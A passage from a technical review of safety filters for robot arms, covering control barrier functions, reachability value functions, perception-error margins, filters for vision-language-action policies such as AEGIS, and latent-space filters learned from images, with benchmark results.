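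A more serious problem concerns variables that the barrier leaves free. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, show that a filter can satisfy its constraint perfectly while some other part of the state grows without limit, even though the unfiltered controller would have kept it steady. Their simplest example has three state variables:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u, ẋ₃ = 3x₁ + x₂ + cx₃.

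The barrier must keep x₁ from becoming negative. It acts on x₁ and its derivative x₂, which leaves x₃ as the internal state. Without the filter, a standard controller brings the system to rest for both c = −1 and c = 1. With the filter, the system still settles for c = −1, but for c = 1 x₃ grows without bound. When c = 1, a positive x₃ grows by itself, and only a negative 3x₁ + x₂ can bring it down. The barrier condition keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ from becoming negative, so their sum, 3x₁ + x₂, cannot become negative either, and no action the filter permits can bring x₃ down.

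Choi and colleagues derive conditions under which this does not have to happen, and call them minimum-phase conditions after a related idea in control theory. The central quantity is μ, the amount by which an action exceeds what the barrier demands. The filter forces μ to be zero or positive, so the internal state has to be one that a non-negative signal can stabilise. For a robot with a single input, their main theorem says that some permitted control law keeps the whole state bounded if four things hold:

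- a feedback rule with μ ≥ 0 brings the internal state back to rest exponentially fast from any starting value;
- this stabilising effect is strong enough compared with how sensitively the internal state reacts to the barrier's values;
- the decay rates in the barrier condition are high enough;
- h does not change arbitrarily steeply, and the robot starts where h and the further functions built from it, such as h₂, are all non-negative.

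For linear systems with one input, the first condition holds only if the internal state settles by itself, as it does for c = −1. The theorem also assumes actuators without limits, which no robot has. It guarantees only that a suitable control law exists, so a learned policy behind the same filter may still drive the internal state away from equilibrium.

They illustrate this with a simulated cart that balances a pole, where the barrier keeps the pole within 60° of upright. A plain filter kept the pole within the limit but let the cart drift away. A control law designed to satisfy the first condition also let the cart drift when the barrier's decay rate was 2, but kept everything bounded at a rate of 10. With a second motor at the pole's pivot and a constraint in the quadratic program that pulls the cart back, the pole reached its target of 55° without crossing 60° and the cart stayed in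 place. Engineers who put a barrier on one part of a robot therefore need to check how the filter's corrections affect the rest of the robot.

### Using an HJ value function as the barrier

The h in the gripper example is the safety value function V from the previous section. V can serve as h in general because, inside the maximal safe set, the best evasive action keeps V from falling (V̇ ≥ 0). The barrier condition requires only V̇ ≥ −α(V), and −α(V) is never positive there. V therefore satisfies the condition for every choice of α, and the filter combines the largest possible safe set with gradual corrections.

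Derajić notes two restrictions. First, the argument covers only states inside the safe set. Once the gripper is past the edge, the condition would require more than full braking, so the filter cannot bring it back. A smaller safe set leaves some braking power in reserve, so the barrier condition can return the robot to the set after a slight violation. Second, V can have kinks, where it has no gradient. This happens midway between two glasses, where the nearer glass changes and the slope of V changes with it.

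Hirsch and colleagues extend CBFs to functions with kinks by defining a viscosity CBF, which at a kink must satisfy the barrier condition for every smooth function that touches it there from above. For systems without disturbances, they prove that viscosity CBFs are exactly the continuous functions that guarantee both staying in the set and a bounded speed of approach. They are also exactly the functions that an HJ computation leaves unchanged when α is built into it. The wider definition is useful in practice because no differentiable CBF can certify even a square, which has corners. The theorem establishes that suitable actions exist, but it doesn't supply a quadratic program that finds them at a kink.

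Numerical errors in V also affect barrier filters. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) warns that a switching HJ filter is vulnerable to errors in the gradient of V. A barrier filter uses the same gradient in every correction, and Derajić points out that a wrong gradient produces a wrong constraint even where the sign of V is correct.

A barrier designed by hand avoids the HJ computation but usually covers fewer of the safe states. For their pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues solved the HJ problem on a grid of 101 by 201 points, which took about a minute on a laptop. Their hand-designed CBF needed only some algebra. Its safe set is an ellipse of angles and speeds that covers about 19% of the permitted range, while the maximal safe set, estimated with a linearised model of the pendulum, covers about 49%. The filter therefore excludes more than half of the safe states. In their comparison,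 the filters with the largest safe sets changed the policy's commands least.

A minute of computing is acceptable for a pendulum, but the value function of a seven-joint arm is too large to store on a grid. Derajić trains neural networks to supply barrier candidates without a grid, for systems with up to 13 state variables. The networks that learn only a correction to the measured distance cannot classify a known obstacle as safe, even when the correction is wrong. They are still not guaranteed to be valid barriers, because the robot may reach a state from which no permitted action keeps it inside the predicted set.

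## How errors about the scene weaken a filter's guarantee

So far, the gripper's filter has had the exact distance to the glass. In a kitchen, it has to estimate that distance from camera images, and it computes its safety value or barrier from the estimate. The guarantee therefore holds for the estimated scene. It holds for the real scene only if the filter has correct information about how the robot moves, the objects' positions and shapes, which objects the robot must avoid, and properties that a camera can't show, such as mass and friction.

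### What each kind of error does

Errors about the robot's motion are the easiest to allow for, because a wide enough disturbance bound covers them, as it did with the worn brake. Filters for VLAs usually simplify the motion further by assuming that the hand moves at exactly the commanded velocity, and they rely on a separate low-level controller to make that true.

This kind of disturbance bound does not cover errors in the estimated position. Suppose the cameras place the glass 2 cm too far away. A least-restrictive filter starts to brake when the glass appears to be 6.25 cm away but is actually 4.25 cm away, so the gripper hits it at 0.28 m/s even though the brakes work perfectly. The disturbance in the reachability equation affects how the state changes, but here the filter starts from the wrong state. Underestimating the size of the glass has the same effect.

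If the glass is missing from the list of obstacles, the filter permits every action that hits it, however large the safety margin. If the list includes the cup that the robot is supposed to pick up, the robot can't finish its task.

A heavy load has the same effect as the worn brake. A slippery load may slide out of the grip while the robot brakes, and a barrier based only on distances does not account for this.

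### AEGIS, from an instruction to a barrier

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built AEGIS, a filter that has to get most of this information from images. It works with an existing VLA without retraining.

At the start of a task, AEGIS gives a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) the instruction and a picture of the scene. The model must name the single most critical obstacle, for example "red milk carton". An object detector finds the named object in the picture, and two depth cameras supply points on its surface. AEGIS removes points outside the workspace, discards the 20% farthest from the centre, and keeps the largest remaining cluster. It then computes the smallest ellipsoid that encloses this cluster. A second ellipsoid, with half-widths of 6, 12 and 11 cm, represents the robot's hand.

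The barrier h is the signed distance to the obstacle's ellipsoid from a plane that touches the hand's ellipsoid. If h is positive, the plane separates the two ellipsoids. The plane can roll around the hand to where the gap is widest, which makes the filter less conservative. A quadratic program then corrects the VLA's action under the same condition as in the gripper example, ḣ ≥ −10h. This takes 0.36 milliseconds per step, less than 2% of the control cycle.

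Hu and colleagues prove that the hand will never collide with the obstacle, provided that AEGIS has identified the obstacle correctly and that the two ellipsoids completely enclose the hand and the obstacle. One processing step can violate the second condition. It discards the farthest 20% of the points to remove stray measurements, but on a tall bottle it may also remove the neck and the base, making the ellipsoid too small.

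### What remained after 1,600 episodes

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO, which adds household objects as obstacles to 16 tasks from LIBERO, a standard collection of simulated manipulation tasks. At Level I the obstacle stands near the object the robot has to pick up, and at Level II it blocks the path. Each task has 50 random arrangements per level, for a total of 1,600 episodes.

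The VLA was π0.5, one of the strongest available. When it controlled only the hand's position, the filter raised the share of episodes without collisions from 18.7% to 77.9%. When it also controlled the hand's orientation, the filter raised that share from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 50.9% to 68.1% with position only and from 57.8% to 67.5% with both. Hu and colleagues explain that an unfiltered robot often knocks over an obstacle, which then blocks its view of the object it needs.

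With AEGIS, the robot still collided in 22% to 31% of episodes. Hu and colleagues give three main reasons: the system picked the wrong obstacle, it located the obstacle badly or underestimated its size, or an arm link hit something. The first two break the theorem's assumptions, and the theorem does not cover the arm links, so none of these failures contradicts it. On a real Franka arm, the unfiltered policy hit the obstacles and AEGIS avoided them, but Hu and colleagues present these tests as a video, without counts.

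### Corrections can take the policy out of its training data

Even a correct intervention may leave the robot in a state that the policy handles poorly. Hu and colleagues observed that AEGIS sometimes steers the hand over an obstacle to a height that rarely occurs in the training data. The VLA may then move erratically and never return to its task. They call this safety-induced distribution shift.

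It probably contributed to the results on the Long tasks, which have several steps. With full actions, AEGIS raised collision avoidance on these tasks from 16.5% to 59.8%, but task success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The filter intervenes more often during longer tasks, which gives the policy more chances to get lost.

Engineers can also train the policy on the corrections. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes FailBank, a method that lets the policy act unfiltered and records what a barrier filter would have done. It then screens these records by outcome and uses them to update the policy. In one of the paper's examples, AEGIS keeps intervening near some bottles until time runs out.

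### Which assumptions the 2026 filters relax

AEGIS selects one obstacle at the start, treats it as stationary, guards only the hand, and corrects actions after the VLA has generated them. Four filters published in 2026 each remove at least one of these restrictions.

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, a filter that identifies the object the VLA is about to handle and treats everything else as an obstacle. It finds the object by reading a single attention head, a part of the neural network that weights regions of the image. In π0.5, one head reliably indicates the current target. Reading it takes 0.8 milliseconds, so the filter can update its choice at every step rather than choosing once. If no object clearly stands out, the filter treats every object as an obstacle.

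Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with a fixed filter that gets the true obstacle from the simulator at the start and never updates it. The fixed filter stands in for AEGIS but has a better source of information. When obstacles moved for 1.5 seconds, the average collision rate over the four task groups was 71% with the fixed filter and 27% with KNOWS. When obstacles were static, the fixed filter did better, at 21% against 27%, but the remaining collisions show that choosing the right obstacle is not enough to prevent them all.

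**A static scene and an unguarded arm.** *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) presents a filter that covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks the obstacle's movement in the camera image. Over six conditions, five of them with a moving obstacle, the collision rate was 65.6% without a filter, 35.7% with AEGIS and 27.3% with the new filter. Task success barely changed, from 62.9% without a filter to 61.4% with the new one.

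In the same study, when the obstacle moved 30 cm away, the collision rate was 30.3% if the filter kept using the obstacle's original position. It fell to 22.4% with tracking and to 18.4% with the exact shape and motion from the simulator. In another comparison with exact information, the collision rate was 21.9% when the filter guarded only the hand and 14.4% when it also guarded the other links. Better perception and wider coverage both reduced collisions, but even together they didn't prevent all of them.

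An average collision rate can also hide errors in identifying the obstacle. The rate stayed at 22.4% when a vision-language model's description of the obstacle replaced a hand-corrected one. But in 6 of 624 episodes, the model produced the same plausible but wrong phrase, and the filter treated a different object as the obstacle.

On a small physical arm, Agarwal counted contact with the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. Agarwal treats the reduction as an empirical result rather than a guarantee, partly because the filter carries out the VLA's original action when no action satisfies all the barriers.

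In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) divide the workspace into small cells, mark the occupied ones, and solve Poisson's equation in the free space. The solution is zero on every obstacle surface and positive elsewhere, so it can serve as a barrier for objects of any shape, without ellipsoids. The filter enforces this barrier at hundreds of points on the arm and adds points on any object the robot grasps. The proof holds only if the map contains every obstacle and the held object doesn't slip in the grip.

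The collision rate on SafeLIBERO fell from 76.9% to 8.8%, compared with 27.0% for AEGIS. Without the points on the held object, the rate was 23.3%. But only 55.5% of tasks succeeded, compared with 68.1% for AEGIS. The share that succeeded without a collision was about the same for both (52.1% and 54.4%). Some tasks failed because the VLA reached for the wrong object and the filter blocked contact with it. Others needed a detour that neither the VLA nor the filter could plan.

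π0.5 produces its next ten actions by starting from random noise and refining it in ten steps. In *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) apply the barrier during this process. After each refinement step, they predict the path of the hand, compute the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition along the whole path, and let the VLA continue from the corrected actions, so it can adapt the rest of its plan to the detour. They report 82.8% collision avoidance and 81.6% task success. On the Long tasks, success was 76.8%, compared with 43.8% for AEGIS, and they attribute the difference to less distribution shift.

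The following table compares the results with static obstacles. The figures for KNOWS are averages over both levels and all four task groups.

| Filter | Source of obstacle information | Collision rate, without → with filter | Task success, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, position only | cameras | 81.3% → 22.1% | 50.9% → 68.1% |
| AEGIS, full actions | cameras | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
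| AEGIS, rerun in the five-ellipsoid study | cameras | 83.4% → 30.8% | 60.0% → 64.9% |
| Five ellipsoids with tracking | cameras | 83.4% → 27.0% | 60.0% → 60.3% |
| KNOWS | cameras, with a detector trained on the objects | 82.3% → 27.4% | 56.4% → 69.3% |
| AEGIS, rerun in the VLPSA study | cameras, with the true obstacle label | 76.9% → 27.0% | 49.1% → 68.1% |
| VLPSA | noise-free simulated perception | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
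| Barrier during generation | exact positions from the simulator | 81.3% → 17.2% | 50.9% → 81.6% |

Only rows from the same study are directly comparable. Wilkinson and colleagues changed the definitions of collision and success and ran all controllers at 100 cycles a second instead of 20. Agarwal counted a collision whenever the obstacle moved more than 1 mm, as the published SafeLIBERO code does.

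The last row is the hardest to interpret. English and colleagues gave their filter exact positions but compared their results with the figures Hu and colleagues had published for AEGIS with cameras. Their episodes on one group of tasks also averaged 306 steps, whereas Hu and colleagues had stopped such episodes after 300, so the VLA must have had more time, which makes success easier. The gain on the Long tasks is large enough that some of it probably comes from the method, but a test with the same perception and time limit would have to confirm this.

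### Margins for perception error

The simplest remedy for position errors is to treat every obstacle as larger than it appears. If the gripper's cameras can be wrong by up to 2 cm, the filter subtracts 2 cm from the measured distance and starts to brake when the glass appears to be 8.25 cm away. In the worst case, the gripper stops just at the glass. It stops 2 cm short if the measurement was correct, and 4 cm short if the glass was 2 cm farther away than it appeared. The margin also rules out some gaps that the hand could fit through. AEGIS's model of the hand is 12 cm across at its narrowest, so with a 2 cm margin on each side, the hand needs a gap of at least 16 cm.

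Measurement-robust CBFs generalise this idea. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the filter has only an estimate x̂ of the state, and that the estimation error is at most ε. The action must then satisfy

∇h(x̂)·(A(x̂) + B(x̂)u) − ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

The constants L₁ and L₂ bound how quickly the terms of the ordinary barrier condition can change with the state. An action that satisfies the stricter condition at x̂ satisfies the ordinary one at every state within ε of x̂, including the true state. The problem remains convex, so it can still be solved quickly. When ε = 0, the filter is the same as the ordinary one.

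If the gripper follows speed commands instantly and h is its distance from the glass, L₂ is zero and the condition reduces to the fixed margin, u ≤ 10(d̂ − ε), where u is the speed and d̂ the measured distance. For robots whose response to an action depends on the state, L₂ is positive and large actions need more margin than small ones. If ε is too large, some states may have no action that satisfies the condition.

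Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested this on a Segway, a two-wheeled self-balancing machine. In simulation, the Segway drove towards a boundary while its position estimate was off by 0.4 m. It crossed the boundary after three seconds with an ordinary filter but stayed inside with the measurement-robust one. They also ran the robust filter on a real Segway with a stereo camera.

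The guarantee depends on ε being a true upper limit on the error, and object detectors seldom provide one. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, measured the errors of FoundationPose, an established method for locating objects. Its median error was about 1.2 mm on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of short tasks. But on LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, a tenth of the errors for objects the robot had moved were at least 468 mm. A margin that large would leave the arm hardly any room to move over a table.

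A margin too small to guarantee safety can still reduce collisions. When Agarwal shifted AEGIS-style obstacle ellipsoids by 25 mm, the five-ellipsoid filter kept 92% of its reduction in collisions, and at 50 mm it kept 73%. An enclosing ellipsoid is usually larger than the object, so it already provides some margin. Agarwal also ran Morton and Pavone's filter, which uses a robot model that ends short of the open fingertips. Enclosing the obstacle in a sphere, which takes up more space than a fitted ellipsoid, reduced that filter's collision rate from 31.7% to 25.8% in one condition.

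Too much robustness can make the robot unstable as well as overly conservative. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) finds that larger robustness parameters strengthen the theoretical guarantees, but that excessive values make the commands change drastically after tiny changes in the state.

### Simulating unknown mass and friction

Enlarging an object does not help if the filter has the wrong weight for it. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates a planned movement under many possible values of mass and friction. In its example, run entirely in simulation, one robot arm picks up a box and hands it to another.

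Simulating the whole movement for every combination would take too long, so the program simulates it once with the most likely values and finds the moments with the smallest safety margins. Two measures of the margin are the friction force at the fingers as a fraction of the force at which the box would slip, and the motor torque as a fraction of its limit. Both approach 1 as failure gets close. The program then recomputes only these moments for a 48 × 48 grid of combinations and averages the results, weighted by each combination's probability.

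The filter accepts a plan if every average score is below 0.75. When the box's mass and friction were very uncertain, the scores were 0.733 for slipping and 0.781 for the motors, so the filter rejected the plan. A robot could then learn more about the mass and friction by carefully probing the box. Johansson and colleagues imitated this by entering narrower ranges for both by hand. The scores fell to 0.319 and 0.367, and the filter accepted the plan.

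Averaging is less conservative than a worst-case bound, but it gives a weaker guarantee. A plan could pass even if it is certain to drop a few heavy boxes, as long as it is very safe with most others. The shortcut adds another weakness, because each critical moment starts from the state that the most likely values produce. With a much heavier box, the robot might never have reached that state. Johansson and colleagues state that the method gives no absolute guarantee. It also needs a well-calibrated simulator and a separate fallback policy, which they did not have.

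Bolla's study shows how accurate such a simulation has to be. The filter gets an exact copy of the simulated scene and tries out the VLA's next action sequence there. If the sequence would push a bystander object more than 5 mm, press too hard or break another rule, the filter tries 15 alternatives and two short lifting movements. On LIBERO-10, the share of safe episodes rose from 70.5% to 94.0%.

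Bolla then shifted the objects in the filter's copy of the scene. A median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10. Part of the loss came from the 5 mm rule, since a shifted object may already appear to have moved too far. Even so, 3.18 mm is much smaller than Agarwal's 25 mm. A filter needs millimetre accuracy to predict the result of a light touch, but can tolerate centimetres of error if it only has to keep the hand away from an object.

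Friction errors mattered even more. In a separate test on recorded decisions from LIBERO-10, the filter had to replace an unsafe action with a safe one. It succeeded 82% of the time with a median position error of 9.42 mm, but only 64% to 69% when its friction values were off by 10%. Choosing at random would have succeeded 44% of the time.

The method has drawbacks even with exact information. Task success on LIBERO-10 fell from 88% to 83%. When the VLA's own action was unsafe, the search took 5 to 8 seconds on an eight-core machine, although the robot needs a new decision every quarter of a second. At 43% of the unsafe decisions on LIBERO-Spatial, none of 64 actions sampled from the VLA was safe, so without a fallback the filter had no safe action to choose.

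## Filters learned from images when no equations are available

The filters in the last three sections need equations, a simulator or a list of obstacles. Engineers have no usable equations for how an open bag of candy spills, and avoiding obstacles doesn't prevent the spill. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a safety filter for such cases from camera images, recorded robot actions and labels marking which images show a failure.

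### Why a spill is hard to write down

A reachability filter needs a state, a model of how the state changes, and a margin function. All three are hard to provide when a robot lifts an open bag of Skittles. The state would have to include the shape of the soft bag and the position of every candy inside it, which the cameras can't show. The model would have to describe how the gripper, bag, candies and table push on one another. The margin function would have to measure how close the bag is to spilling, and there is no obvious formula for that.

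Preventing toppling is hard for a similar reason. If the robot may touch, push and tilt a block as long as the block doesn't fall over, safety depends on whether the block will settle upright again, not on the distance between arm and block. Whether it settles depends on its tilt, its speed and the friction under it.

The failure, however, is easy to recognise, since anyone can tell from a picture whether there is candy on the table. Kim and colleagues say engineers need learned filters for liquids and deformable objects, because nobody can work out the contact forces analytically.

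### Four steps from images to a filter

The first step is to train a world model. An encoder compresses the camera images into a latent, a list of numbers that describes the scene, and a transition model predicts the next latent from recent latents and the robot's action. For the candy bag, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs on a Franka arm. The robot moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag without spilling in 150, and spilled candy in the other 150. The latent is still large, with 384 numbers for each of 256 image patches, and no one assigned a meaning to any of these numbers.

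Next, people label the images that show spilled candy, and a small neural network ℓ(z) learns to output a positive number if the latent z comes from a safe image and a negative number if it comes from an image of a failure. This failure classifier replaces the signed distance as the margin function.

The third step solves the reachability equation with latents in place of states:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over u of E[V(z′)] }

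Here z′ is the next latent predicted by the transition model, and E averages over the predictions if the model gives more than one. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate solution, using the discount factor described earlier. It trains on imagined rollouts, which are sequences of latents generated by the transition model. The real robot doesn't move during this step, so it causes no more spills. Each rollout starts from a recorded image. In a simulated test with a car, rollouts lasted only 25 steps, because longer ones drift away from anything in the data. Training produces both V and a fallback policy, even though no one has shown the robot how to prevent a spill.

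Finally, a least-restrictive filter checks the robot's actions 15 times a second. It lets an action through if V is above 0.3 at the latent the world model predicts. In theory the threshold could be zero, but a higher one leaves room for errors in V and for delays.

The car test allowed a comparison with an exact solution. Working from images and the car's heading, the filter misclassified 2.4% of all states, mostly by labeling safe states unsafe. Its fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states that the exact solution marked as safe, compared with 246 for a network that received the car's true position.

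### Blocks that may be touched but not toppled

In a second simulation, an arm had to grasp and lift a green block placed closely between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. Training had penalized the learned policy for every toppled block, but it still toppled at least one in 36% of 50 runs. The filter reduced this to 20% and raised the share of runs in which the robot lifted the green block without toppling a red one from 64% to 80%.

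Nakamura and colleagues also tried a filter that estimates the risk of a future failure and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. One threshold reduced violations to 28%. A stricter one reduced them to 22%, but the robot left the task unfinished in 70% of the runs.

In one recorded sequence, V predicted a failure 14 steps before the classifier ℓ detected it. V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks were just starting to tip, which means it estimated that no sequence of actions could still prevent a fall. ℓ used the same latents but only classifies the present image, so it turned negative at step 28, when the blocks had fallen.

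A monitor that relied on ℓ would therefore raise its alarm after the damage. If V is correct, an alarm at step 14 would also be too late to save these blocks. The filter has to reject an action before then, which is why it evaluates the predicted latent rather than the current one. The 14 steps come from a single sequence, so they don't show how early V detects trouble in general.

### The candy-bag test

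For the test on the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad policy. An operator gave 100 demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside so nothing could fall out. When the bag was open, the same motion poured out the candy.

In a small test, the policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter, often losing most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled candy in 4 of 15 runs, losing a single candy in three of them and 24% of the bag in the fourth. The filter also didn't hinder a well-trained policy, which dropped one candy in 15 runs both with and without it.

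The same filter also worked when a human operator controlled the robot. It overrode the motion when the operator pulled the bag's closed end up sharply, but only slowed the movement when the operator moved the bag from side to side.

Nakamura and colleagues then replayed a motion known to cause a spill, but with different bags and a different background. The filter still prevented spills with Skittles bags in other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer, although it started to intervene before the spill with the classic ones. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognises a differently coloured bag as similar, while the transition model has only learned how one kind of bag moves.

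The guarantee doesn't rule out failures like this one. Even if reinforcement learning solved the equation exactly, the robot would be safe only "in its representation of the world", as Nakamura and colleagues put it, and the method doesn't bound the difference between that representation and the real bag. In practice, the world model, the classifier and V also contain errors, so the evidence for safety is empirical. The method also needs examples of failure, because a world model can't predict spills reliably if its training data contain none.

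### When the world model predicts the wrong future

The problem is worse when the robot enters a situation that the training data don't cover. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a car that had never entered a certain forbidden area. When they used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove in, it predicted that the car would jump out of the area to a safe place. Researchers call such false predictions hallucinations. A filter that uses them will treat the forbidden area as safe.

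Their method, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar situations as failures. It trains several small networks, five in the manipulation tasks, to predict the next latent from the same data but from different random starting weights. Where the data are plentiful, the networks tend to agree. Where the data are thin, they tend to disagree, and the disagreement u serves as a measure of how little the model knows. The margin function becomes

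min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is a threshold and κ a positive scaling constant. The margin is now negative if the image shows a failure or if u exceeds ε. Because V builds on this margin, the filter also avoids actions that would lead to unfamiliar situations later on.

Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration, a method that uses held-out examples to keep a chosen kind of error below a chosen rate. The held-out runs resemble the training data, so the calibration limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one. It doesn't limit how often the filter mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one, which is more dangerous, because there are by definition no examples of unfamiliar situations to calibrate on.

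In a simulated test of UNISafe, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block ended up resting on the bottom one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the policy failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. The share of runs that ended without success or failure rose from 1% to 8%. A variant whose uncertainty measure included ordinary randomness as well as lack of knowledge failed slightly less often (18%), but 28% of its runs ended without either outcome.

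Disagreement is only an indirect sign of error, however, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. In Cao and Bansal's *When World Models Lie* (2026), a simulated car drove onto a slippery patch that made it 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks still agreed with each other, and the car hit the obstacle.

At each step, Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the world model's error directly by comparing the predicted latent with the one the encoder computes from the new image. The recent errors set a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest V within that radius, so it is more cautious when the model has just been wrong. In 480 runs, a real arm tried to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, this filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter.

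Like a monitor, this filter reacts only after something has gone wrong, in this case a prediction. Cao and Bansal offer no formal safety guarantee. Their theorem bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the tomato falls on the floor.

Even with an accurate world model, a filter can overestimate safety if the outcome depends on something the cameras can't show, such as friction. This happens because the equation for V averages over possible outcomes. For example, if an action leads to a state with V = 0.8 nine times out of ten and otherwise to a state with V = −1, where failure is certain, the average is 0.62. The filter therefore allows an action that fails 10% of the time.

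Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, replace the average with the worst plausible outcome. As in the pursuit game behind robust HJ reachability, an imaginary opponent picks the prediction that is worst for the robot. The opponent can choose only predictions that are close to the model's own and lead to latents similar to those in the training data. They calibrate both limits on held-out runs. Without the second limit, the opponent can pick physically impossible events. In their main simulation, the filter built without that limit was so cautious that the robot never completed the task.

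In that simulation, an arm tilts one block so that a second slides off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness vary. One policy failed in 54% of runs, both without a filter and with the original latent filter. With the worst-case filter, it failed in 19%, and its success rate rose from 44% to 73%. In another test, a real arm slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, and the spatula's friction varied between runs. The worst-case filter reduced failures there from 44% to 13%.

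### Latent barriers that correct actions gradually

The filters above are all least-restrictive. In theory, V can also serve as a control barrier function, which would correct actions more gradually. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* why this fails for a V learned in the usual way.

One reason is that the classifier learns only whether an image shows a failure, so its output jumps from positive to negative with little in between. V has the same jumps, so almost all actions look equally safe until the last moment. The other reason is that reinforcement learning mostly tries the fallback policy's cautious actions. V is therefore inaccurate for the actions the task policy proposes, which a barrier filter has to compare.

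LatentCBF changes the training in two ways. First, it penalises the classifier unless its output ℓ changes at a steady rate along the line between a safe latent and a failed one. This penalty needs no extra labels, and in a car simulation it reduced the average largest jump of ℓ in one time step from 1.2 to 0.17. A theorem shows that limiting the steepness of ℓ also limits the steepness of V, provided that the dynamics don't amplify small differences too strongly. Second, LatentCBF trains V on an equal mix of actions from the fallback policy and from a task policy.

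At run time, the filter uses Q(z, u), the learned safety value of taking action u at latent z. It looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies

Q(z, u) − ε ≥ (1 − η)(Q(z, π*(z)) − ε)

where π* is the fallback policy and ε is now a small safety margin. This is the discrete-time barrier condition from earlier, with Q − ε in place of h. Since this is again not a quadratic program, the filter samples thousands of actions, discards those that violate the condition and picks the closest of the rest. With 7,600 samples, this takes about 10 milliseconds.

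Another candy-bag experiment used a policy that had learned both safe and unsafe grasps, with 20 trials from each of three starting arrangements.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without spilling | Lifted the bag safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the smoother classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, but only the full LatentCBF turned most of the prevented spills into successful lifts. It slid the hand to a safe grasp, whereas the switching filter mostly held the robot in place. LatentCBF stalled only in one of the three arrangements, where it sometimes moved the robot into positions that the policy's training data didn't cover. AEGIS had the same problem with VLAs.

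### Constraints that a user can set at run time

Each of these filters has a fixed failure set, and changing it normally requires retraining V. A household robot may have to keep crumbs out of one corner of the table today and a different corner tomorrow. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the failure with a picture, for example of small objects lying in the forbidden area.

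The failure set then consists of all latents too similar to that picture's latent. Raw latents are a poor basis for this comparison because two images can resemble each other in ways unrelated to safety. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train an additional network on images with known object positions, so that similarity reflects how close the objects are. During reinforcement learning, they pick recorded images at random and treat each as a failure to avoid. The resulting V takes the current latent and the forbidden latent as inputs, and the user can change the forbidden latent without retraining.

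Agrawal and colleagues compared AnySafe with three fixed filters, each trained for one forbidden area, on a real robot arm that swept small objects across a table with a brush. When they chose a forbidden area between two of those areas, only AnySafe recognised it as unsafe.

The user can also set the threshold for what counts as too close by labelling example pairs of images as similar or not. In a car simulation, Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the threshold for forbidden circles with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, and the car's closest approach to the centre averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m respectively. The method has only been shown to work for images like those in the world model's training data, so a user can't rely on it to prevent kinds of accident that the data don't contain.

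### How many safe actions the latent forces a filter to refuse

A filter that works on latents can only use information that the encoder has kept. If the encoder gives a safe scene and a dangerous one the same latent, any filter using that latent must treat both alike, either accepting the dangerous action or refusing the safe one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) turns this limit into a measure of conservatism.

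Mootz and colleagues start from recorded transitions, each consisting of a latent, an action and an outcome. A transition is a hazard if the fallback policy could not prevent a failure after the action, and safe otherwise. Since two latents are almost never identical, they group transitions with similar latents and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell contains at least one hazard.

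Suppose that the data contain 100 safe transitions and 20 hazards, spread over four cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards | Decision if no hazard may pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | accept |
| B | 30 | 0 | accept |
| C | 25 | 1 | refuse |
| D | 5 | 19 | refuse |

Cells C and D contain hazards, so the overlap is (25 + 5)/100 = 30%. An encoder that placed cell C's single hazard in cell D instead would reduce the overlap to 5%.

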